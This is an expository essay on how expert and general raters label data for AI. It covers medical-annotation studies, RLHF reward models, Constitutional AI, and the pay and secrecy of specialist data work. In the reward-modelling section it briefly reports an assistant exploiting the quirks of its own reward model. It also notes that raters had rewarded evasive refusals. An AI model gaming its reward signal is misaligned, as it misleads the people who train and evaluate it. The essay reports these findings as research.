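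Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tried a stricter procedure. Three retina specialists graded the images independently on a five-point scale, from no retinopathy to the most severe form. They then reviewed every image on which they differed, partly in live sessions, until they agreed. The researchers compared the final grades with the majority of the same specialists' first grades on 1,813 images clear enough to grade.

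After discussion, the specialists raised the grade of 97 images and lowered that of 16. The final grades put 210 images at moderate disease or worse, the usual threshold for referring a patient. The majority vote had missed 25 of these, including 22 graded as having no retinopathy. Individual specialists did worse, with sensitivities between 74 and 82 per cent, though they rarely gave false positives. These figures make adjudication look slightly better than it is, because they treat its grades as correct.

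A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the adjudicated one. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which accounted for 36 per cent of cases. Another 20 per cent involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like lesions. Dust on one camera appears in many photographs, so it can mislead several graders repeatedly, and voting and statistical weighting handle such shared errors badly.

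Some of the disagreement was about definitions. The retina specialists found grey areas in the official scale, for instance between moderate and severe disease, and agreed on more precise boundaries as they worked. Some had also been counting fatty deposits within two optic-disc widths of the centre of vision as a reason for referral, while the protocol's limit was one. The specialists said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. A model trained to match their grades would therefore learn a somewhat stricter standard than most clinics use.

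Krause and colleagues could not adjudicate every image, so they trained on more than 1.6 million with ordinary grades and used just 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose the model's settings, such as image size. Against the adjudicated standard, the AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for the 2016 model to 0.986. Larger images alone raised the 2016 model's score to 0.960. The rest of the gain came from several changes made together, including more training data and a newer architecture, so it's unclear how much the better labels contributed. There is clearer evidence that adjudication helped the researchers choose the image size. For mild or worse disease, sharper images barely improved the model's score against the majority vote, but against adjudicated grades the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A team relying on the majority vote might have kept the old resolution, at which a microaneurysm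 could occupy less than one pixel.

Adjudicators usually see only the cases on which the first raters disagreed, so they don't see mistakes that every rater made. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked for such mistakes in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked the answers passage by passage. The annotators unanimously marked an error in only six of the 1,741 passages that made a factual claim and had at least two annotators. The researchers then used GPT-5 to search for errors too, and sent the disputed passages, including those that only GPT-5 had flagged, to medical experts recruited online.

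The experts found errors in most of the passages they saw. An individual annotator had caught 21 per cent of the errors recorded in the resulting labels. GPT-5's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 2 per cent when measured against the first annotators' unanimous verdicts and 90 per cent when the experts' verdicts were added. The second figure is probably too high, because GPT-5 had helped choose the passages for review and the experts read its comments before their final decision. Still, a developer with only the first set of labels would have rejected a useful detector.

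The experts were not a final authority either. Two of them reviewed the same passage in 114 cases. Both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on the other 22, which left almost no agreement once the researchers corrected for chance. In 12 per cent of first judgments, the expert wanted to do more research before deciding.

### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

If specialists can't meet, a developer might instead leave out the less reliable ones. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues tested a way to do this in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023). Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital labelled the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, the oxygen the patient was breathing,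 and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The consultants' agreement was only fair, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.383.

The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven on records from a hospital in Bern. Half of the 2,600 records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (0.174) than about those who died (0.267). So a patient's predicted condition could depend heavily on which consultant labeled the training data.

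A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 on the Bern records. The score is a form of F1 that amounts here to the share of records the model classified correctly, where A was the right answer for patients who left alive and E for those who died. The researchers then checked how "learnable" each consultant's labels were by training a model on some of them and testing whether it could predict the rest. They took a new majority vote using only the consultants whose models scored above 0.7 on this test. A model trained on this vote scored 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost all of the individual consultants' models.

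This filter takes little work and needs no true answers, and it may well remove labels from someone who was tired or applied the scale erratically. But learnable labels aren't necessarily correct. A consultant who wrote A on every record would be perfectly learnable. Two of the most learnable consultants in the study, C2 and C8, used the scale very differently. C2 gave 10 per cent of patients an E and 3 per cent a C, while C8 gave 2 per cent an E and 37 per cent a C. Their models had a kappa of only 0.27 in Bern. The filter would also reject a consultant, who might be the best doctor in the group, whose rules were too subtle for six measurements to capture.

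The scoring may also have favoured some consultants. They had judged how ill each patient was, but the models were scored on predicting whether the patient would leave or die within the hour, and a model got no credit for calling a departing patient a B. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and more generous cut-offs, the filtered vote was only slightly better than the full one. The experiment had 60 training records with few Es among them, so it is stronger evidence that the choice of labeller matters than that this filter is the right remedy.

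### Labels that a model fills in first

Many developers now have a model propose a label and ask a specialist to correct it, which saves time. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a randomised trial in which 17 research staff searched clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, with and without an AI system. With its help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the staff were more accurate and agreed with each other more often.

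Higher agreement has drawbacks here. If B and C both start from the same suggestion and leave it unchanged, their labels are partly copies of one opinion. Any method that treats the labels as independent will overstate the certainty of the combined label, and an adjudicator who reviews only disagreements will never see the case.

How often people correct a wrong suggestion depends on their experience, their attitude to AI and how much work the correction takes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which an AI tool had falsely marked. For the falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the tool and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. These readers weren't labelling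 data, but annotators face much the same temptation to accept a wrong suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a non-medical experiment, annotators who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made significantly fewer corrections. People who liked AI were also more likely to let errors through.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for labelling retinal lesions in which clinicians always start from the model's proposal. Its designers made wrong boxes easy to delete and required two clinicians to review flagged cases, but they had not yet measured how often clinicians confirm a false proposal. They were particularly concerned about microaneurysms, the lesions ophthalmologists in the Google study missed most.

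The apparent benefit of AI assistance can depend on whose answers count as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) tested adolescents with no medical training. AI assistance seemed to improve their labels when the researchers scored them against a dataset's original answers. When an independent panel of radiologists supplied the answers, the improvement was small and no longer statistically significant.

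### Missed cases and false alarms

The table shows the results different rules would give for 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have the disease, if doctors A, B and C err independently. The doctors' verdicts are the same in every row.

| Rule for labelling a patient as diseased | Diseased patients missed | Healthy patients labelled diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Any doctor reports disease | 5 | 391 |
| At least two doctors do | 62 | 92 |
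| All three doctors do | 203 | 6 |
| Weighted probability above 0.1 | 19 | 127 |
| Weighted probability above 0.5 | 30 | 70 |
| Weighted probability above 0.6 | 73 | 36 |

A weighted probability threshold of 0.5 beats the majority vote in both columns, and in this example it means following doctor A every time. Statistics alone can't determine whether 0.1 or 0.5 is the better threshold, because the lower one finds 11 more diseased patients but wrongly labels 57 more healthy ones. The lower threshold makes sense if a missed case is about nine times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true of a treatable cancer and false of a condition whose follow-up test is dangerous.

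At Google Health, development teams that included clinicians made this choice. An engineer and a clinical specialist typically designed the labelling task together and tried it on a small group before hiring more labellers. One radiology specialist told Freeman and colleagues that labellers differ in how readily they report disease unless the instructions specify which way "we prefer them to be". The wording of the question can also steer them. If the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, the specialist recommended asking labellers whether they can rule a condition out. Labellers' habits may come from their usual work, since doctors who screen the public tend to err towards finding disease, while those who treat advanced cases are often warier of unnecessary procedures.

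A developer can postpone part of the decision by storing the probability, 0.56 for the scan in the example, instead of a yes or no. It can also adjust the finished model. Krause and colleagues set theirs to catch as much retinopathy as possible, as a screening tool should. When the model's grade differed from the specialists' by two or more steps, it was too severe in 53 cases and too mild in 3.

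## How raters for general-purpose assistants are chosen, and how specialist feedback differs

Many requests to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, such as a request for a condolence letter, have no correct answer, so developers show raters two answers and ask which is better. A retinal photograph, by contrast, has a correct grade, even if three specialists must argue before they find it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. Most people can pick the kinder of two condolence letters, but far fewer can pick the safer of two drug doses.

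### From a choice to a score

Reward models usually learn from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that InstructGPT's developers used. Its predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to every score would change nothing, so the developer has to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their raters' own written answers to zero. Gaps also add up, so if A is one point ahead of B, and B is one point ahead of C, the formula predicts that raters will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

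Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5, and a rater then chooses A. The formula gave that choice a probability of 0.38. Training reduces the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.97. It does so by raising A's score and lowering B's, both in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, A rises to 1.31 and B falls to 1.19, and the predicted probability of choosing A becomes 0.53. If A had started two points ahead, the scores would have changed about a fifth as much. In a real system, the step changes the parameters of a large network, which also changes the scores of similar answers, so the choices of a few dozen people can affect answers that none of them has read.

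A reward model can capture disagreement among raters that is then lost during reinforcement learning. If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, which accurately reflects the split. Suppose the assistant starts by giving each answer half the time. Always giving A would raise its average score by 0.42, while Ouyang and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the earlier model, weighted by 0.02, would subtract only 0.02 × ln 2, or 0.014. Leaving aside their extra term for predicting ordinary text, training would therefore push the assistant towards giving A almost every time, although 30 raters preferred B.

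The scores are also reliable only within limits. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on helpfulness predicted their raters' choices about as often as the formula predicted it would. They then split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train an assistant. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was learning the quirks of that reward model as well as what raters liked.

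### The raters of 2022

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' judgments with their own on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. They also marked candidates' written replies to sensitive requests out of 7 and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. The cut-offs were flexible, but the researchers looked for at least 75 per cent agreement with their own judgments and an average mark of 6.

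The researchers also wrote the instructions, revised them during the project, and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences". They listed other influences, including the raters' own preferences and the requests that OpenAI's customers sent.

Of the nineteen contractors who answered a demographic survey, ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The researchers generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, so the questions where a specialist would have helped most probably received the least feedback.

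The effect of the screening is unclear. A second group of contractors from the same suppliers took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened raters). The screening may still have mattered for sensitive material, which was a small part of the data.

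Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hired others on Upwork. About 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced some 80 per cent of the early data. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and raised varied, interesting subjects, because they thought these people would also judge answers well. They didn't select workers for agreeing with Anthropic. When they later compared choices on about 320 pairs of answers, workers and researchers agreed only 63 per cent of the time, while guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

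These workers held conversations with the model, chose between two replies at each turn, and continued from the one they chose. In separate sessions they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of the two. The project collected about 160,000 comparisons in all. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but also supplied worked examples of good and bad replies and discussed difficult cases on Slack with a core group of about 30 workers.

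The workers' degrees and writing ability did not make them reliable judges of facts. The detailed instructions asked them to check claims, but the researchers expected little checking, and workers often chose replies with broken web links. The reward model had a similar weakness. In its worst failure on one test, it scored a detailed account of American presidential elections far above an admission of not knowing. The account wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The case was unusually hard for the reward model because Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, and it had trained only on text from other models.

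Bai and colleagues considered using agreement to measure the quality of workers' judgments, and had some workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between sophisticated replies was harder. A developer that kept only workers with high scores could remove the people who asked the best questions.

### Models that judge by written principles

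The market for raters has changed considerably since 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes material from 2026, Lambert describes developers buying comparisons from specialised suppliers and agreeing with each supplier on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using ratings from AI models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI ratings those companies use. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 that workers from data platforms still choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

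Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known form of AI feedback, in 2022. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the developer starts with a model trained only to be helpful and gives it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticises each of its answers against a written principle and then rewrites it. The developer then trains a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

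The next stage resembles ordinary training on comparisons, except that a model replaces the human rater for questions of harm. It receives two answers and a principle drawn at random from the list, then answers a multiple-choice question about which answer to choose. The developer uses the model's probabilities for the two options to compute the label. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the label is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75 in favour of A. The reward model then learns roughly what it would have learned from a group of people if three quarters of them had preferred A.

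Written principles make it easier to change how a model is meant to behave. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this with the laborious work of teaching raters a new policy and having them label new answers. It also notes that human raters had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, whereas models trained with principles more often engaged with the question and explained a refusal. A model's ratings should also be more consistent than those of many human raters, but a consistent model that misreads a principle will make the same mistake in every case.

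Principles don't guarantee that the model learns what people value, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and proposes testing whether they endorse the same principle when it is worded differently. For example, nearly every doctor would approve of "respect autonomy", but that is weak evidence of how they would want an assistant to reply to a patient who has decided to stop taking insulin.

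By January 2026 Anthropic had replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, and the company treats it as the "final authority" on how the model should behave. Askell and Carlsmith led the writing, working with colleagues, several Claude models and many other contributors, and outside experts gave feedback.

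Under this arrangement, when a specialist such as a doctor compares two answers, the result is one comparison among many thousands. Persuading the company to change a sentence about medical advice could affect every ranking in which that sentence matters, but the company decides whether to change it.

### Extension, evidence and authority

The developer has to decide what a rating is for, whether the rater is a freelancer or a surgeon. Coyne's three roles lead to different answers at every stage, and evidence is used differently when the question is about a fact than when it is about a community's views.

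| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the developer's labels or among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
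| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement, because views may really differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither kind of agreement | By whatever rule is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

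The argument for combining raters' answers to a factual question into one verdict rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. When the question is what a community thinks, a majority verdict hides how opinion is divided, and the developer may need to know that the split was 60–40.

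Coyne argues that a developer cannot combine authority with extension. Raters who represent the public must be free to disagree with the developer, and they lose that freedom if the developer removes dissenters, trains the rest on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a rater can't follow both the developer's opinion and the facts when they differ. But when the developer simply wants the assistant to be accurate, following its wishes means following the facts, and it should choose raters who know them. Authority and evidence are the easiest pair to combine. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

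A developer that mixes roles carelessly will probably run into what Coyne calls self-defeat, in which one part of the process undermines another. For instance, a developer that wants to learn what a community finds offensive shouldn't remove raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne sees minor cases in both of the 2022 projects. OpenAI wanted raters who shared its researchers' judgments, but also asked raters which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. Anthropic relied on its workers' own judgment, but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. The criticism of OpenAI seems a little harsh, because researchers who know they would miss some insults may want raters who would catch them. That looks like the case in which Coyne allows extension and evidence to go together.

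Unclear instructions lead raters to judge answers by different standards. OpenAI told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could take that to mean the company's policy, another their own opinion, and another the opinion of the public, and the reward model would learn from a mix of all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. In an earlier project on summarising text, which Ouyang and colleagues cite, researchers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, the same as InstructGPT's raters, even though the researchers presumably knew what they were looking for.

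Coyne is most concerned about misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it used them. A company might say that it had good reason to trust independent experts, or that it deferred to representatives of the public, when it chose people who agreed with it and overruled the others. The raters would then appear responsible for harmful answers although the company had kept control, which Coyne compares to laundering.

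Coyne advises the developer to choose a rater's role by asking what, if anything, would make the rater's answer correct. Whether a medication dose is right depends on facts, so the developer should treat ratings as evidence and find people who know more than its own staff. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on what a community thinks. Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne would let the company decide because it owns the product. Coyne would let the public decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. That example is more debatable, because the election has a factual answer, as Coyne accepts, and someone who cares most about accuracy could reasonably object to putting the assistant's response to a vote.

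Other considerations matter when the nature of the question doesn't settle which role raters should have. The extension role keeps responsibility clearly with the developer, which is useful when someone must answer for harm. The authority role gives the public a say in decisions that affect it, instead of leaving them to a few designers.

Since one answer can raise all these questions at once, Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, with raters and rules suited to each. This costs more, and somebody must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. Coyne replies that a single overall rating also involves weighing them, only less openly, and that developers can use the three roles to decide who should set the weights. Both points are fair, but the developer still makes that decision.

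Constitutional AI also mixes roles. The principles extend the developer's own preferences, but the model applies them using what it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about the meaning of words such as "harmful". Coyne regards this as a kind of evidence about moral ideas or community standards. In the variant Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people chooses the principles, so the model extends that group's judgments instead of the developer's.

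### What a credential supports

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much paracetamol is safe for someone who drinks heavily. A pharmacist's judgement of the dose in the reply is evidence about a fact. Whether the reply should also urge the user to drink less is partly a question of values. The pharmacist may have seen such advice put people off asking for help, which is useful evidence. But a pharmacy degree or medical licence doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how much a person's wish to be left alone should count.

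The developer could promise to follow the decisions of a panel of pharmacists, much as governments set up independent agencies and agree not to interfere with them. The panel's power would then come from that promise, and its members' qualifications would be a reason to make it.

A rater's choice between two whole answers doesn't separate judgments of fact from judgments of value. If one reply gives the right dose with a lecture and the other gives a slightly high dose without one, the pharmacist's choice doesn't show the reason for it, and may not show how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate the strength of each preference, but discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Among the preferences they kept, one based on a potentially lethal dose counts the same as one based on readability. If the developer asked about the dose and the tone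 separately, it could use the pharmacist's answer about the dose as evidence and ask someone else about the tone.

Screening specialists against a developer's own answer key can select for agreement with the developer and exclude the independent evidence they could have provided. Suppose the key covers 100 yes-or-no questions about drug safety and is wrong on 25 of them. A pharmacist who is right 96 per cent of the time, whether or not the key is, will match it on 72 of the 75 questions it gets right and 1 of the 25 it gets wrong. With only 73 matches, the pharmacist will miss a 75 per cent cut-off despite being able to correct most of the key's mistakes. Someone with no training who has learned to reproduce the key 80 per cent of the time will pass, despite being right on only 65 questions.

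The remedy is to test specialists on questions whose answers don't depend on the developer's opinion, such as how to read a scan from a patient whose biopsy results are known. Where there are no such questions, other specialists can write the answer key, though the test will then favour candidates who share those specialists' habits.

Instructions can have the same effect as screening. A clinician who rates replies strictly by a company's guide applies the company's view wherever the guide is clear, and adds independent evidence only where the guide leaves room for judgment. The guide may contain evidence from specialists, as in OpenAI's mental-health work, where outside clinicians reviewed the definitions before others used them. A clinician who thinks the guide is wrong needs a way to say so outside the ratings, because a developer checking for agreement may mistake dissenting ratings for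 careless ones.

The table compares typical arrangements, and individual projects differ.

| | General raters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Screening tests, writing samples or agreement with researchers | Training and practice in a field, sometimes with a further test |
| Instructions | The developer defines a good answer, or leaves raters to use their own judgment | The developer sets the task, and specialists may comment on the definitions |
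| Cost | Low enough for tens of thousands of comparisons, though OpenAI usually paid for only one opinion on each | Higher for each judgment, with fewer people available |
| Checkability | Researchers can often read the answers and judge for themselves | Often needs another specialist, a later outcome or an automatic test |
| What disagreement means | Different tastes, different readings of the instructions, or carelessness | On a fact, a mistake or a hard case; on a value, possibly a difference that more expertise won't remove |

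General-purpose and specialist feedback differ less than they did in 2022, because developers of general-purpose assistants now buy specialist work as well. According to Lambert, demand for people who can label mathematics and programming is so high that developers must book them weeks ahead. Besides comparing answers, people now mainly write the requests that models train on and work on tasks at the limit of what the models can do. Some of these specialists spend little time choosing between answers. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can mark one answer correct and another wrong and turn them into a comparison, so the developer may need the mathematician mainly to write the problem. A psychiatrist still has to compare two replies to a frightened patient, because no program can make that judgment.

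## How specialists are recruited, paid and informed

Developers often buy specialists' work from data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. The developer orders a certain kind of data, and project managers at the data company turn the order into instructions. Specialists carry out the instructions, and other workers review the results before delivery. The specialists are usually independent contractors, and many never learn which developer ordered the work.

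Some orders for specialists pass through more than one company. Mercor began in 2023 as a largely automated staffing agency. In early 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, Scale AI asked it for 1,200 software engineers. Scale had grown by organising hundreds of thousands of people to label data, and it now needed people with professional skills. So many AI developers then approached Mercor for professionals that it began selling training data itself. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion.

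### From the advertisement to the finished task

Josh Dzieza gives the fullest first-hand account of this work in a 2026 feature for The Verge. He interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

One worker, Katya, was a freelance journalist and then a content marketer until AI took over much of the work. She clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. A company called Crossing Hurdles had posted it, but the link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin eventually questioned her on camera about her résumé. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, says these interviews last about 20 minutes and candidates can retake them up to three times. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's staff then review the interview.

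A few weeks later Mercor offered Katya a job. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. On the project's Slack channel she found hundreds of people already at work. For each task, a writer invented a request to a chatbot, then wrote the ideal reply and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

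Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days after that. The next offer, to rate chatbot conversations for qualities such as tone, arrived at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. A third project was much like the first, but Katya now had to write requests that the model would fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

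Workers call such requests "stumpers". Developers want them because a model learns little from a task on which all its answers already get full marks. Some projects produce them through what Mercor calls world-building. A team of consultants, lawyers or bankers acts out a corporate project, such as a fictional mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business, and writes a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. A second team uses those documents to set tasks that the model fails, then writes the ideal answers and grading criteria.

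The sudden stops come largely from the way developers work. People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. The chemists finish a batch, and the work stops while the developer trains on it and measures the effect. The developer may then want something slightly different, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the price the data company quoted is now too low, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

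About half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk, and data companies compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The data companies recruit more contractors than they need, because contractors cost them nothing while waiting for work.

### Pay and the size of the workforce

The highest reported rate is $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to an interview with its chief executive, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*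 (2026).

The best-paid jobs get the most press coverage, so a wider sample is more useful. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects hourly rates from data companies' public job boards. For each field, the table shows the median rate at the highest-paying company and at the lowest-paying one over the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest company median | Lowest company median | Companies compared |
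|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Advertised pay seems to depend more on the company than on the profession. The highest medians differ by a factor of only 1.6 between fields, while within a field the best-paying company advertises between 3.7 and 10 times as much as the worst. Part of the gap between companies may arise because they hire in different countries, but that can't explain all of it. Among jobs open to people in the United States, the highest-paying company still advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest in the typical kind of work.

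These are advertised rates, and earnings also depend on how much work people get. A doctor who works five hours a week at $180 an hour makes $900, while a colleague who works forty hours at $37 makes $1,480. Fortune reports that some of Mercor's contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Katya had applied for dozens of jobs and gotten three.

Rates can also fall during a project. Lindsay, a graphic designer, was one of about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited them to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16. That is below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people there who were already on the project could continue at the new rate.

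Others have done well from the work. One playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier, called the jobs "incredibly helpful" in an interview with Nieman Lab. Nobody has to accept an offer, but a doctor with a full-time post can turn down an evening of poorly paid rating work more easily than someone who has just lost a job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found both kinds of people in the workforce, along with recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

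The size of this workforce is uncertain because the companies' figures measure different things. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 per cent of them in the United States. Dzieza reports that, according to Mercor, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that total is a poor guide to how many are working at any one time.

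Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's gross revenue from AI training has reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. If Handshake spent all of that on contractors at $100 an hour, it could pay about 5,000 people to work full time. So even a company that is very large for this market can have steady work for only a small share of the people registered with it.

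### What specialists don't know about their work

Most workers know a project only by its codename. If they discover who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement lets workers say little more than that they provided expertise in a certain field to "a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they make up substitute codenames to use in public, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven.

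Annotators often don't know the purpose of their work. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped speaking. He guessed that he was helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations, but nobody had told him.

An expert's best answer can depend on what the answer is for. Suppose a pharmacist is writing an ideal reply about the maximum dose of a drug. A reply for patients should probably give one cautious figure and say when to call a doctor, while a reply for prescribers should explain how the limit changes with kidney function. The pharmacist should avoid cases on which good pharmacists disagree if the client wants test questions, but those cases may be the most useful ones if the client wants to teach a model to express uncertainty. Some specialists would also care about the purpose itself.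 A doctor might be glad to help a model answer patients' questions but refuse to help an insurer's model reject claims.

Developers have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy. A large order for chemistry tasks would reveal to rivals where a developer's model is weak, and raters who don't know whose model they are rating can't favour it. Neither reason requires hiding from raters whether an answer is meant for patients or doctors. Sometimes the data company doesn't know much more than its contractors. A senior employee at one such company told Dzieza that developers withhold information from these companies partly because they are still looking for the best price and partly because they aren't sure what data they need.

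Secrecy also weakens the specialists' bargaining position. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that raters can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. A radiologist who spent a year correcting a company's model, for example, may not be able to name the company on a résumé.

The best-known dispute over what contributors knew concerns FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard, unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, and Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians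 who had contributed substantially did not know that OpenAI would be the only company with access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as an independent check. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but that for 50 of them it would receive only the questions, not the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician,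 believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

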